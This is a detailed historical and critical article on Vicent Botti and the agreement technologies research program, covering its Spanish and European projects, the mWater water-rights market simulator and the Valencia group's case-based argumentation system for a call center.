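# Vicent Botti and the agreement technologies research program in Spain and Europe

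## The research program and Botti's part in it

Agreement technologies are methods and tools for building computer systems in which programs acting for different people make agreements and carry them out. The research program that developed them, also called agreement technologies, ran from 2007 to 2013 through a large Spanish project and a European network. Vicent Botti, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), was one of the Spanish project's three main researchers. In 2025, he argued that its results should guide the design of agents that run on large language models.

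### Why programs need to agree while they run

In this field, an agent is a program that pursues goals on someone's behalf and decides for itself how to act. Ossowski, Sierra and Botti concede in *Agreement Technologies* (2013) that researchers have never agreed on what separates agents from ordinary programs. The three instead use a list of properties that the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew up in 1995. By that list, an agent works mostly without human intervention, interacts with other agents and with people, responds in time to changes around it, and takes the initiative when an opportunity comes up. Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system, whether they cooperate or compete.

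Jennings's team wanted agents that would organize a trip or a social event for their owners, or haggle for them on eBay, according to the University of Southampton's *Agents which haggle and resolve conflict* (2009). An agent arranging a weekend in Lisbon for four friends, for example, has to deal with agents that represent hotels and airlines. Other companies wrote those agents, and the friends' agent may not have dealt with any of them before. Agents from different builders can join or leave this kind of system at any time, so it is called an open system.

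Ossowski, Sierra and Botti argue that software has always depended on some kind of agreement, though who makes the agreements and when varies. A programmer who writes a loop relies on the language designer's definition of a loop. The two never discuss it, and the definition stays the same while the program runs. Large projects also need explicit agreements, so project leaders and programmers write down what each component will accept and return, then build to that specification. People still make these agreements before anything runs.

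The friends' agent cannot work this way. Its programmer does not know which hotel agents it will meet, has no access to their code, and cannot assume that they will behave next month as they do today. The agents therefore have to settle the terms themselves when they meet, including what "free cancellation" covers, in what order they send messages, and how long the hotel has to confirm. They may have to revise these terms later. In this program, an agreement is an explicit description, produced by the agents, of how they will interact.

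The more open a system is, the more its agents have to settle through such agreements. If one company publishes a fixed interface and everyone else writes to it, people have already made the agreement and the agents have little left to settle. Most web services of the time worked this way. Their designers fixed the order of messages in advance and kept it outside the programs, an approach that Ossowski, Sierra and Botti regard as unworkable once partners come and go.

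They compare the role of an agreement to type checking, which routinely tests whether a program gives a procedure the kind of value it expects, such as a number rather than a name. A system could similarly use an agreement to test whether an interaction is correct. But unlike a procedure, which runs when it receives the right values, an agent "may choose whether to fulfill an agreement or not", according to COST, the European body that funded the network. Much of the research examined the consequences of that freedom.

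### The name and the agenda

Wooldridge introduced the term "agreement technologies" in 2004, in conversations at AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents. Jennings used it as the title of a keynote in Compiègne, France, in September 2005. The keynote's abstract, *Agreement technologies* (Jennings, 2005), is about negotiation, in which agents exchange offers until they accept common terms or give up. Jennings wrote that systems whose agents negotiate were "fast becoming commonplace" and that the talk would explore how to design the mechanisms and strategies for negotiation. He reused the title for a paper two years later (Jennings, 2007).

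Carles Sierra, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) near Barcelona, made the subject much wider. In 2007, for the Spanish project, he set out five areas of research:

- semantics, or how agents come to mean the same thing by the same words;
- norms, explicit rules that oblige, permit or forbid an action and that an agent may be able to break;
- organizations, structures of roles, goals and authority among agents;
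- argumentation and negotiation, the first of which is the exchange of reasons for and against a position;
- trust, an estimate of how another agent will behave.

These later became the layers of a single design, but the definition of the field never fully covered them. The preface to *Agreement Technologies* still describes agents that negotiate to reach mutually acceptable agreements, in almost the same words as Jennings's abstract, although four of the five areas are about something other than negotiating.

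Botti presented his version of the agenda in an invited talk, *Agents and Agreement Technologies* (Botti Navarro, 2010; he also publishes under his second surname). He described it as the latest step in a history of programming that runs from machine code through procedures and objects to agents. In his account, peer-to-peer networks, grid computing and web services had made computing a matter of interaction between programs, and applications were coming to resemble societies whose members enter and leave. He proposed a new way for one program to invoke another, which he named "call-by-agreement". In an ordinary call, the first program names a procedure and the procedure runs. Under call-by-agreement, the two agents must agree on the action, within a set of norms, before the call goes through.

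At the end of that talk, Botti conceded that most of the software industry had yet to take up either agents or agreement technologies. By contrast, object-oriented programming, which builds software from units that bundle data with the procedures that use it, was already standard. Most companies that used agents counted as early adopters. He listed applications of agents in general, including automated trading, supply-chain scheduling and the control of steel works, but none of them needed call-by-agreement.

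### The Spanish project and the European network

The Spanish project, titled "Agreement Technologies" (grant CSD2007-00022), ran from 2007 to 2013. Its partners were the IIIA (part of the Spanish National Research Council, CSIC), the UPV, and the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid. Consolider, a scheme the Spanish education and science ministry created for research projects too big for ordinary grants, funded it. Consolider projects received an average of €5 million over five years, according to the science news agency Agencia SINC, though this project's own budget may have differed.

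The project made some effort to get its results out of the universities. At the end of 2009 a public foundation awarded CSIC €104,310 to hire a technology-transfer manager for the project (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Anuncio de la convocatoria de ayudas para la contratación e incorporación*, 2009). Across three industry days in Madrid, Valencia and Barcelona in 2011 and 2012, researchers demonstrated their work to companies, pitched ideas for spin-off firms to people from industry and a business school, and tried to solve problems that companies had brought.

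The European side was COST Action IC0801. COST (European Cooperation in Science and Technology) is an intergovernmental network, and an Action is one of its four-year programs of cooperation on a single topic. According to the University of Zagreb's *Agreement Technologies* project page, IC0801 ran from 17 October 2008 to 16 October 2012. Sascha Ossowski of the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos chaired it. According to a COST call for proposals from the period, an Action's money supports meetings, conferences, short scientific exchanges and outreach. It does not pay for research. National grants such as Consolider paid for the members' salaries and laboratories, and the Action's mission was to coordinate this already funded work.

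The best account of what it did is a set of slides from April, *Agreement Technologies* (Ossowski, 2013), which shares its title with the book. The total budget was €433,281, of which half went on meetings and a little over a quarter on research visits. With 193 working-group members from 25 COST countries, the budget comes to about €560 per member per year. Eight institutions from outside the COST area also took part, from as far away as Argentina and New Zealand. Each of Sierra's five areas had its own working group, and the groups met together twice a year, usually alongside a major conference.

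Measured against its founding agreement, the Action did far more than it had promised:

| Activity | Planned | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Research visits | 15 | 94 |
| Training schools | 1 | 6 |
| Workshops and conferences | 15 | 38 |

Visits lasted 30 days on average, and early-career researchers made 84% of them. More than 400 students attended the schools. Ossowski also reports 190 joint publications, for which the plan had set no target.

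These are good numbers for a small budget, and they show that a scattered group of researchers became a community. But they measure joint activity, such as visits and papers. The slides have no figure for how many companies or public bodies, if any, went on to run a system whose agents make agreements.

### The book and the conferences

The Action's main publication was the volume *Agreement Technologies*, which Springer published around the start of 2013. It has 37 chapters in seven parts, and more than 90 members of the Action contributed. Ossowski edited it with fifteen co-editors. The first part covers agreement from the perspectives of computing, law and cognitive science. The working groups wrote the five middle parts, one for each area. The last part has eight chapters on applications, from ambulance coordination to a virtual sales assistant. The book appeared in a series on law and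 technology, which suits it because so much of it is about norms, contracts and institutions.

In his foreword, Wooldridge wrote warmly about the field but judged that researchers were still "quite some way" from computers with the social skills that people have.

A conference series grew out of the workshops. The first International Conference on Agreement Technologies was held in Dubrovnik on 15 and 16 October 2012, the last two days of the Action's funding. It drew 80 participants and 71 submissions, of which the organizers accepted 27 as full papers and 25 as position papers. The second was held in Beijing in 2013. Every edition from 2015 on was held jointly with EUMAS, the general European conference on multi-agent systems, starting with those in Athens, Valencia, Évry and Bergen. The seventh was planned for Thessaloniki in April 2020, but the organizers postponed it to September and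 moved it online because of the pandemic. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no later edition.

The agreement technologies conference series lasted eight years, and by the end it was small. In 2020 its committee accepted six full papers and the EUMAS committee accepted 32, as Bassiliades, Chalkiadakis and de Jonge report in *Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). The gap is more likely due to the subject merging back into the wider field than to the pandemic, which affected both conferences. Several papers on negotiation and argumentation in the 2020 proceedings would have fitted either conference, and the editors put some of them in a joint session.

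### What Botti did

Botti received his doctorate in computer science from the UPV in 1990 and went on to lead its artificial intelligence research group, GTI-IA. He was one of the Consolider project's three main researchers and also led "Advances on Agreement Technologies for Computational Entities" (AtforCE), a project funded by the Valencian regional government. He neither coined the term "agreement technologies" nor chaired the European Action.

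In the 2013 volume he was one of the fifteen co-editors and co-wrote three chapters. Chapter 1, with Ossowski and Sierra, makes the case for agreements at run time. Its list of open problems follows a short article the three had published two years earlier, Sierra Garcia, Botti Navarro and Ossowski (2011), in *Agreement Computing*. The other two chapters describe applications. Chapter 30 covers a call-center system whose agents argue over how to solve customers' problems, and chapter 33 covers mWater, a simulated market in water rights. Two other members of his department, Estefanía Argente and Vicente Julián, were also co-editors, and at least a dozen of the book's authors worked there.

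Botti built software as well as promoting agreement technologies. Much of the 2010 talk is about THOMAS, a software framework that lets agents set up organizations, advertise their services, and find and combine those of other agents. He presented it as meeting a practical need, because developers can make little use of techniques for norms, trust and negotiation until a platform brings them together.

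In May 2025 Botti was a full professor at the UPV, director of its artificial intelligence institute, VRAIN, and director general of ValgrAI, a Valencian graduate school and research network (VRAIN, 2025). His most important award is the 2018 José García Santesmases national computer science prize, which the Spanish Computer Science Society and the BBVA Foundation give for a whole career. The report on the ceremony, BBVA (2018), credits him with three decades of work on artificial intelligence. It describes only one line of his research, modeling how loss aversion affects economic decisions, and does not mention agreement technologies.

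## How agents make an agreement and what holds them to it

In the program's account, agents interact in two phases. They first generate an agreement and then execute it. Sierra Garcia and colleagues argued that web services, file-sharing networks and grids of pooled computers also worked this way, although the agreement often stayed implicit.

The friends' agent and the hotel's agent can settle what terms mean, the order of messages, the deadlines and which values are acceptable, such as a price in euros with tax included. They can work out their agreement from scratch or pick a ready-made one.

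### Checking an interaction against its agreement

The three authors proposed "agreement-checking" as a counterpart to type checking. They define it as an analysis, made while the programs run, of whether a particular interaction satisfies an agreement. The definition is informal, and their 2011 article doesn't include a formal language for agreements, an algorithm or an implementation. In chapter 1 of *Agreement Technologies*, they kept the comparison with type checking, dropped the term and left further formalization to future work.

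The comparison also has limits that they do not discuss. A type checker can tell at once whether a value is a number, but many of a hotel's promises are about the future. When the hotel's agent confirms a booking, a checker can test whether the message has the right form and came in time, but not whether there will be a room. If there is no room, the checker can report the breach only after it has happened.

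Something also has to run the check. With types, both pieces of code depend on a compiler or language system that does this. The friends' agent and the hotel's agent may share no such system, so somebody has to provide a third party that both accept.

### Five layers

Ossowski, Sierra and Botti arrange the five research areas as a tower in which each layer supplies something to those above it. In their account, the lower layers define and narrow the space of possible agreements, and agents then choose one by negotiating.

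Semantics is the bottom layer. Each agent may have its own ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms and how they relate. One hotel's "double room" may have two beds and another's only one, so the agents have to match their vocabularies before any promise about rooms means much. The researchers knew of no method that did this at scale. The web had too many ontologies, some of them enormous, for people to match by hand.

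Norms, written in these shared terms, define which agreements are valid. A norm might require every booking to allow cancellation up to two days before arrival. The unsolved problem is how an agent can read a norm it has never seen and adjust its behavior. Programmers of the time mostly wrote services for a fixed environment and verified the code before it ran.

Organizations narrow the space further, often through norms. An organization might give only certain roles the authority to approve a group discount. The authors did not know how to decide how many agents a task needs, or which should do what, when any of them may leave or stop cooperating. They also said that no one had worked out how agents could create an organization's rules on the fly.

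Agents use negotiation and argumentation to choose a particular agreement from those that the norms and the organization permit. Because agents cannot inspect one another's internal workings, the authors conclude that they can reach terms only by negotiating. But the number of possible deals can be huge, and an agent has to trade one term against another, such as a lower price against a stricter cancellation rule. Participants and rules may also change during the negotiation, although game theory and classical planning often assume that they stay fixed.

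Trust, at the top, draws on the record of agreements that agents have made and kept, and helps an agent decide whether to deal with the same partner again. Two problems remained open. An agent needs to know how far past experience applies to a new case, since a hotel that is reliable with single rooms may be careless with groups. It also needs some idea of other agents' relationships, because one agent may cheat to favor a friend.

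Information can also travel down the tower. The chapter describes norms as a way to secure good behavior in advance and trust as a way to secure it afterward. In its view, the results of trust models should influence how norms evolve. If many hotels cancelled late, for example, a new norm could require them to pay a deposit. The chapter gives no mechanism for this. Elsewhere in the volume, Henrique Lopes Cardoso and colleagues describe a modest one in ANTE, their platform for automated business contracts. A buyer's agent can use a supplier's doubtful record as a reason to propose a penalty clause, which changes that one contract but not the general norms.

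The areas depend on one another in a less orderly way than the tower shows. Its designers suggest that agents could negotiate what their terms mean and agree on which norms to adopt. Agents would then need the fourth layer before they had the first two. Fabio Paglieri, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council, finds this circularity in every route to agreement. Norms, for example, help people agree only if they already accept those norms. He considers the circularity healthy in human societies, where each agreement makes the next one easier. He had the impression that software designers mostly avoided it by building in the initial agreement by hand.

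### A sale of water

Botti and his colleagues built mWater, a simulated market in a river basin's water rights. *mWater prototype review* (Botti, Garrido and colleagues, 2010) explains that they chose this subject because Spanish law let holders of water rights trade them only in a drought or another severe shortage, so real transfers were "practically nonexistent". A simulation would let policy makers try looser rules before changing the law.

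mWater is an electronic institution, a software environment that fixes which agents may say or do what, and at which stage. Its designers divide the market into scenes, each with its own roles and order of messages, and write a script for how agents move between scenes. An agent decides for itself what to bid. But if it bids out of turn, the bid has no effect. The institution is thus the third party that the idea of agreement-checking left out, although people wrote its rules beforehand.

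Garrido, Giret and colleagues describe the stages of a sale in *mWater, a Case Study for Modeling Virtual Markets*. Suppose a farmer expects to have water left over this season. Her agent first has to prove that she holds a water right, which she may have inherited, bought outside the market or newly received from the authorities. The agent then registers the right and her details, which the market's staff will need if they have to enforce a sale.

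Inside the trading hall, her agent can see open trades, current agreements and drought warnings. It asks a staff agent to open a trading table and chooses between face-to-face bargaining and several kinds of auction to make the sale. A table manager admits only eligible buyers and runs the sale.

Pablo Almajano and colleagues, who built a simplified version called v-mWater, give the rules of one such auction. The price rises in steps, and a buyer who skips a step cannot rejoin. The bidding stops when only one buyer accepts the new price. If nobody accepts it, everyone who bid at the previous price wins, and the system divides the water among them proportionally. The authorities may cap each irrigator's purchases, for example at 40% of the water on offer, to prevent a monopoly.

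The farmer now has a buyer and a price, but the sale is not yet valid. Staff agents check the deal against formal conditions and the basin's water plan. If it passes, both parties sign a contract, which makes the agreement active and allows the buyer to use the water.

At this point other right-holders and outside parties can file a grievance, such as a neighbor's complaint that the transfer has cut his own supply, and this may change or overturn the sale. The parties can negotiate, with or without a mediator, but the outcome does not bind them. Anyone dissatisfied can take the case to arbitration, where a jury hears both sides and issues a binding decision. The institution can also withdraw a water right, temporarily or permanently.

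The team built a working simulator of this design. A user sets the dates, the participants and the trading rules, and the simulator counts the agreements, the water transferred and the conflicts, and scores the traders' trust and satisfaction. Garrido and colleagues report that users could compare dozens of configurations, but not what the comparisons showed about water policy. They also note that some of the decisions affecting participants' behavior were random, and that they still hoped to add trust, planning and argumentation at those points. The simulations were therefore a weak test of whether fear of a bad reputation keeps traders honest.

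An advisory board reviewed the prototype in Valencia in mid-2010. The next year Giret, Garrido and colleagues, in *A MAS Decision Support Tool for Water-Right Markets* (MAS stands for multi-agent system), presented it to other researchers as an aid to policy makers. Garrido and colleagues call the prototype a test case for "a potential actual market". They cite a favorable evaluation by experts but mention no water authority that used the system.

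### What makes an agreement binding

The preface to the 2013 volume contains a modest promise of "mutually acceptable agreements". Two agents can both accept a deal because each prefers it to no deal, even if one gets nearly all the benefit. A deal that both accept may also no longer suit one of them later.

In his chapter, Paglieri distinguishes being in agreement from having an agreement. Two people who both believe that Paris is the capital of France are in agreement, but neither owes the other anything. If they agree to spend their honeymoon there, they have an agreement, and each has a commitment to the other, even if both would have preferred Rome. Paglieri adds that a commitment requires a choice, so a man who promises money under hypnosis has no agreement. A father who promises a ransom to kidnappers does have one, because he could have refused, though with terrible consequences.

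The volume describes three ways to make a software agent keep a commitment that no longer serves its goals: rules that the software makes impossible to break, penalties, and the loss of a good reputation.

Unbreakable rules are the most reliable where they apply. A buyer in an electronic institution cannot exceed a cap on purchases if the software rejects the bid. By Paglieri's test, such a rule does not create a commitment, since the agent has no choice, but it does secure the behavior. However, it only covers actions that the institution's software controls. mWater can block the registration of an invalid sale, but it cannot stop a farmer from opening a sluice gate at night. Garrido and colleagues also argue against turning every regulation into an unbreakable rule, because some regulations require case-by-case judgment and because a market is more realistic when agents can break norms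 and face grievances later.

Proof-carrying code offers a similar guarantee for programs sent from one computer to another. The program arrives with a formal proof that it has a certain property, such as never sending data to a third party, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. This does not help the friends' agent, because the hotel's program runs on the hotel's own server. Sierra Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that no one had found a definitive solution for such remote services, where fraud remains possible.

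Penalties leave the agent free to break the agreement but make it pay for doing so. They fail when the agent would gain more than the penalty by breaking the agreement. Suppose the hotel has promised the friends a room for €100 and owes them €50 if it cancels. If another guest then offers €180 for the room, the hotel gains €80 by cancelling, pays €50 and ends up €30 better off.

Raising the penalty to €100 would remove that profit, but only if the hotel expects to pay. If only seven in ten such cancellations lead to a penalty, the expected cost is €70, and the hotel still gains an average of €10 by cancelling. Someone has to detect the breach, establish whose fault it was and collect the money. If an agent's owner is unknown or has no assets that can be seized, the agent can ignore a penalty of any size.

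If cancelling would also damage the hotel's reputation and lose it €40 in future business, the total expected cost rises to €110 and the hotel does better to keep the agreement. In general, a purely self-interested agent breaks an agreement when *G* > *pF* + *R*, where *G* is the gain from doing so, *p* the chance of having to pay a penalty, *F* the size of that penalty and *R* the value of the future business it would lose. A hotel that is about to close has no future business to lose, so *R* is zero and it cancels.

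How much a breach costs also depends on how other agents keep score. ANTE rates a supplier's trustworthiness between 0 and 1 with the formula 0.5 × (sin *α* + 1), where *α* runs from 270° to 450°. A good outcome raises *α* and a bad one lowers it by more. Suppose that the steps are 15° up and 22.5° down, and that a newcomer starts at the bottom:

| Supplier's record | Score | Score after one breach |
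|---|---|---|
| No agreements yet | 0 | 0 |
| 1 kept | 0.02 | 0 |
| 6 kept | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 12 kept | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With these steps, cheating takes much more off the score of a supplier halfway up than off that of one at the top, which loses almost nothing. A supplier at the top could keep a dozen small agreements, cheat on one large order and still look trustworthy. ANTE has a second component that lowers the score of a supplier that has failed in similar situations before, but this only helps once the supplier has already failed someone.

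Newcomers are harder to judge because honest and dishonest ones have the same empty record, and reports from others help only if someone has already taken the risk of dealing with them. A cheat may also come back under a new name. Sierra Garcia and colleagues think cryptography has largely solved the problem of identity. It can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder has no other keys. To rule that out, somebody has to tie each agent to a person or company, which again depends on law.

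### The view from law

Casanovas (2013), in *A Perspective from Philosophy and Sociology of Law*, recalls that Roman courts did not enforce a bare agreement. The parties had to bring it under one of the recognized kinds of contract or pact, often by using a set form. Modern law instead enforces an agreement unless there is a reason not to. Casanovas writes that the force of the state has backed contracts since the nineteenth century.

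In this view, an agreement between two programs resembles a Roman bare pact in that it needs an institution to recognize it. mWater includes such an institution. A signed transfer is valid because the basin authority's agents accept it, and the jury's ruling would matter in a real market because the authorities could take away a farmer's water right. Agents that meet on the open internet may have no such authority over them.

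Casanovas proposes dialogue as a source of law, so he does not treat the state as the only thing that can make agreements bind. His example is eBay, which by his account had to resolve sixty million disputes a year. Its users came from many jurisdictions and settled through a fixed procedure, under incentives such as reputation. The example supports part of his case, since people can evidently resolve huge numbers of disputes without a judge. But eBay owns the marketplace and can exclude a seller from it, so its users were not relying on dialogue alone.

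He also asks who gets to write the rules, a question the five layers don't cover. Designers can build a working multi-agent system without any democratic values, so he thinks they have to put such values in deliberately. mWater illustrates the difficulty, since Garrido and colleagues concede that they built the simulator for policy makers, who could change the market's rules and compare the results. They were still working on letting farmers and others with a stake in the water take part.

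### The case for some disagreement

Paglieri questions agreement as a goal. He calls agreements the grease of society and not its glue, because people make them to get things done and stay together only as far as that helps. Failing to agree on what to do can be harmful, as when a negotiation breaks down, but he thinks a group needs some differences of opinion because they let it explore several plans before committing to one. Crowds also tend to judge well only when their members hold varied opinions and form them independently.

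He thought agreement technologies were unbalanced in this respect, because researchers had developed many ways to remove disagreement but paid much less attention to maintaining it. He made an exception for systems that support buyers and sellers, whose aims already conflict, so his objection barely applies to a market like mWater.

It applies more strongly to agents that plan together. If they all rely on the same reputation reports, they may all favor the same partner for the same mistaken reason. Paglieri wanted designers to build in sources of disagreement as well as methods for resolving it, and to pay more attention to this as agents became more autonomous. He did not propose a way to do it.

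## Agreeing by argument: the call-center system

Agents that plan together, the case that worried Paglieri, need a way to choose between conflicting opinions. The Valencia group built a system that does this for a call center. Its agents hold records of different past problems, propose different solutions to a new problem, and argue until one solution prevails or time runs out.

Stella Heras, who also publishes as Heras Barberá, designed the underlying framework in her doctoral thesis, *Case-Based Argumentation in Agent Societies* (2011), supervised by Botti and his colleague Vicente Julián. Heras, Botti, Julián and Jaume Jordán adapted the framework to the call center and described the result in *Arguing to Support Customers* (2013), chapter 30 of the *Agreement Technologies* volume. They also published a longer journal account, *Argue to agree* (2013), with funding from the Consolider project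 and AtforCE.

### Why the technicians' agents argue

The company that ran the call center already used an earlier system from the group that suggested solutions to technicians by adapting the solutions of similar past problems, a method called case-based reasoning. Heras, Jordán and colleagues thought that a single store of every technician's experience would be costly to maintain and partly out of date. Technicians might also refuse to contribute, since many companies reward them for outperforming their peers, and confidentiality agreements may forbid them to share what they know.

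In the new design, each technician has an agent with its own records. When a customer reports a fault, the call center opens a ticket that lists features such as the type of fault, the operating system and the make of the computer. A group of agents then has to agree on one solution.

The designers preferred past cases to rules because arguing from rules requires someone to write down how the whole domain works and check for conflicts whenever a rule changes. Heras Barberá expected this to be hard in an open system, whereas an agent can easily record what happened.

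### What an agent stores

An agent keeps two kinds of record. One, the domain-case, describes a past problem and its solution. *Towards Real-Time Argumentation* (Navarro, Heras and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an HP computer running Windows XP that restarts at random. One agent's record of a similar fault lists reinstalling the operating system as the solution and efficiency as the value it promotes. Values are general aims, such as accuracy or saving resources, and each agent ranks them in its own order.

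An argument-case describes a past argument, including the problem, the solution it supported, the attacks on it, and whether it still stood at the end. The case also records the roles, group and any known values of those arguing, and whether one had authority over the other. A link to the whole dialogue lets an agent see how long the dispute lasted. The agent can therefore look for arguments that worked on similar opponents, as well as solutions to similar faults.

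### How an agent chooses its proposal

An agent first compares the ticket with its domain-cases and keeps those that are similar enough. The solutions from those cases become its possible "positions", the framework's word for proposed solutions. The agent sorts these by the value they promote and starts with those that promote the value it ranks highest. An agent that ranks savings above accuracy will propose its best cheap repair first, even if an expensive one fits the fault better.

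Among positions that promote the same value, the agent calculates a support factor from its argument-cases:

*SF* = *w*₁*PD* + *w*₂*SD* + *w*₃(1 − *RD*) + *w*₄(1 − *AD*) + *w*₅*ED* + *w*₆*EP*

The six weights, *w*₁ to *w*₆, add up to 1, and each measure runs from 0 to 1:

- *PD*, persuasiveness: of the past arguments for this solution to this problem, the share that stood at the end.
- *SD*, support: the number of arguments for this solution that stood, divided by all past arguments about this problem, whatever solution they favored.
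- *RD*, risk: of the arguments for this solution that stood, the share that had met an attack.
- *AD*, attack: the average number of attacks on those arguments, rescaled so that the possible position with the fewest gets 0 and the one with the most gets 1.
- *ED*, efficiency: how quickly the dialogue ended after such an argument, rescaled so that the quickest gets 1 and the slowest 0.
- *EP*, explanatory power: the average number of records behind those arguments, rescaled so that the most gets 1 and the fewest 0.

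The agent then combines the support factor with *Sim*, the similarity between the ticket and the past problem:

suitability = *w*·*Sim* + (1 − *w*)·*SF*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is choosing between reinstalling the operating system and replacing a driver, and both promote its favorite value. It has stored ten arguments about this fault, five for each solution. Four of the arguments for reinstalling stood, three of them after an attack, compared with two for the driver, one of them after an attack. Reinstalling also drew more attacks on average, led to longer disputes and had more records behind it. All six weights are equal, and *w* is 0.5.

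| | Reinstall the system | Replace the driver |
|---|---|---|
| *PD* | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| *SD* | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 − *RD* | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 − *AD* | 0 | 1 |
| *ED* | 0 | 1 |
| *EP* | 1 | 0 |
| Support factor | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Similarity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Suitability | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The agent proposes reinstalling the system because that past fault is more like the present one. If the designer lowers *w* to 0.25, the scores become 0.53 and 0.56, and the agent proposes the driver instead.

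The support factor measures success in argument. Whether a repair worked affects the choice only through the domain-cases, which agents update after the customer's feedback. Oddly, a solution that has lost every past argument gets zero on *PD*, *SD* and *RD*, the same as one that no agent has ever proposed.

### Attack, defense and rank

All the agents can see one another's positions, and each challenges those that differ from its own. The challenged agent may give its reasons, such as the features of the problem, a domain-case or an argument-case, but does not have to. The challenger can attack with a counter-example, which is a past case that also fits the problem but had a different solution, or with a distinguishing premise, which is a feature that makes the cited case a poor match. It can present a counter-example even if the other agent has given no reasons. In the example of the restarting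 computer, a second agent might cite a case in which the solution was to check the memory for errors, or object that the first agent's case involved a different HP model.

If the first agent can answer the attack, its position stays and gains the challenger's vote. Otherwise, it must withdraw the position and propose its next best one, if it has another.

Rank can decide the matter before the evidence does. Administrators have power over everyone else, and experts have authority over operators, the technicians who take the first calls. Those lower down must accept the positions and arguments of those above them. Agents with the same role are free to accept or reject each other's arguments. In Heras Barberá's definition, an agent's argument defeats an opponent's only if all of these hold:

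- it successfully attacks the opponent's conclusion or the reasons for it;
- the agent does not prefer the value that the opponent's argument promotes;
- the opponent has no power or authority over the agent.

An operator with a perfect counter-example to an expert's solution therefore cannot defeat it. Under this definition, whether one argument defeats another also depends on the point of view of the agent that makes it. If one agent puts efficiency first and another puts accuracy first, each may find that its own argument defeats the other's.

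Groups influence arguments less directly, in that a group may impose its own order of values on its members and so change which arguments they can win. Argument-cases also record the group, so an agent can favor experience from a similar setting.

The dialogue ends when no agent has offered a new position or argument for a set time. If all the remaining agents support the same position, they have agreed. Otherwise the position with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the agent that opened the dialogue chooses the most frequently proposed position, or picks at random if several are equally frequent. The customer gets an answer as long as some agent has proposed one, even if the agents disagree.

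### What the tests found

Heras, Jordán and colleagues started from 200 real tickets the call center had already solved and reduced them to 48 cases. Most tests had seven agents, all operators in the same group. Each agent held between 5 and 45 of the cases, drawn at random, and usually 20 argument-cases from earlier trial runs. The team ran each test 48 times, always with a different ticket, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the ticket's original solution.

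The researchers compared three ways to decide: picking at random among the agents' proposals, taking the most common proposal, and having the agents argue. Arguing gave the most accurate answers, improving accuracy by more than 50% when agents held up to 15 cases each. It also increased agreement by more than 80% when they held as few as 10.

Accuracy hardly changed when the team gave agents 20 domain-cases each and varied the number of argument-cases from 0 to 18, so the benefit did not come from remembering past arguments. The tests support letting agents challenge one another's evidence, but they give little reason to think the support factor leads to better repairs.

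An agent that alone had useful argument-cases persuaded the others more often as its experience grew, but when most agents had them, the group almost never agreed because all were equally good at defending their positions. Agents also agreed less often when they did not know one another's values, since they relied on past arguments that did not fit their opponents.

The accuracy results need a further caution. Navarro and colleagues later published error rates for seven agents working on the same 48 cases. If each agent's *k* cases are a separate random draw, the chance that none of the seven holds the case for the ticket in question is (1 − *k*/48)⁷. This chance is close to the error rate they found:

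| Cases per agent | Chance that no agent holds the ticket's case | Tickets unsolved or wrongly solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 40% |
| 10 | 19% | 17% |
| 15 | 7% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 4% |
| 25 | under 1% | 0% |

Neither account mentions removing the ticket's own case from the agents' records before a run. The tests therefore seem mostly to have measured whether a group could find and support a member that already had the answer. That ability is useful and probably explains why arguing beat majority choice, since one well-informed agent can easily lose a vote to six others. But the tests show little about how the agents would handle a fault none of them had seen.

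In another test, one agent was an expert with authority over the operators and more cases about particular types of fault, and the group's answers became more accurate. Jordán, Heras and Julián (2012) reported the same benefit at the Dubrovnik conference, in *Argumentation Tool that Enables Agents to Argue*. But the expert had both better knowledge and higher rank, so the tests cannot separate their effects. A senior agent with poor records could use the same rules to force through a bad solution. The team postponed studying the effects of group membership because they had too few tickets.

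The agents' temperament also affected how often they agreed. In *Case-based Argumentation Framework. Strategies*, Heras, Botti and Julián (2011) tested one agent against groups with different habits, giving it six tactics in turn, each of which favored one of the measures in the support factor. On average, groups of "argumentative" agents, which challenge every position that differs from their own, agreed in 52% to 67% of the runs, depending on the tactic. Groups of "agreeable" agents, which accept what they can and never challenge, agreed in 17% to 38%, possibly because challenges force out weak proposals. The comparison is shaky, however, because the paper is inconsistent about whether an argumentative agent adopts the position of an opponent that beats it. In the definitions it does not, but in the discussion of the results it does.

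None of these experiments tested agreement between self-interested strangers. The agents did try to win, on the assumption that the company rewarded successful technicians. But one team built them all, they worked for one employer, and they described their cases in a shared vocabulary that the team had written. Their evidence also came from the same 48 cases. Heras Barberá had criticized earlier systems for assuming that agents would be honest and cooperative, but her own conditions for defeat do not include a check that a cited case really happened, so an agent from a rival company could invent one.

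### Arguing against a deadline

Support contracts often set a time limit and penalize late answers. The original agents could not plan for this, so Navarro and colleagues built a version that could. The designer works out the longest time each step can take and limits the number of records, because more records take longer to search. An agent must first produce a proposal, and if it cannot do so in time, it stays out of the dialogue. Otherwise, it spends the remaining time examining other positions and arguing, and it can stop at any point and still have an answer.

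The team tested both versions with a limit of 1.1 seconds, just under the 1.2 seconds that agents needed even with very few records. They counted late answers as failures. With 5 domain-cases each, the original agents solved 10% of the tickets in time and the new ones 50%. With 45 cases each, the figures were 52% and 88%.

The time limit made the new agents less accurate. Without a limit, both versions made no errors once each agent had 25 cases. With the limit, the new agents still failed on 23% of tickets with 25 cases each, and on 12.5% with 45. Because of network delays, their average time stayed close to the limit and sometimes exceeded it. The new method controls how long each agent reasons, but the timing of the exchange between agents was left to later work.

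### Use in practice and the arrival of language models

The call-center company used the group's earlier system, which suggested solutions without any arguing. There is no good evidence that the later version, with arguing agents, ever routinely handled the company's calls. *ArgCBR-CallCentre* (Jordán, Heras and colleagues, 2013) describes it as an application "deployed by using a web interface", which does not show that technicians relied on it in their daily work. Two years later, Navarro and colleagues were still running simulations on the same 48 cases, and they wrote that getting such technologies into industry was "still a challenge".

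At the time of these results, agents could argue only about what their designers had already encoded in a fixed form. Someone had to turn each ticket into a list of features, define the values and write the shared vocabulary. Much of that preparation is no longer needed, because a large language model can read a customer's complaint as written and produce reasons for or against a repair in ordinary prose.

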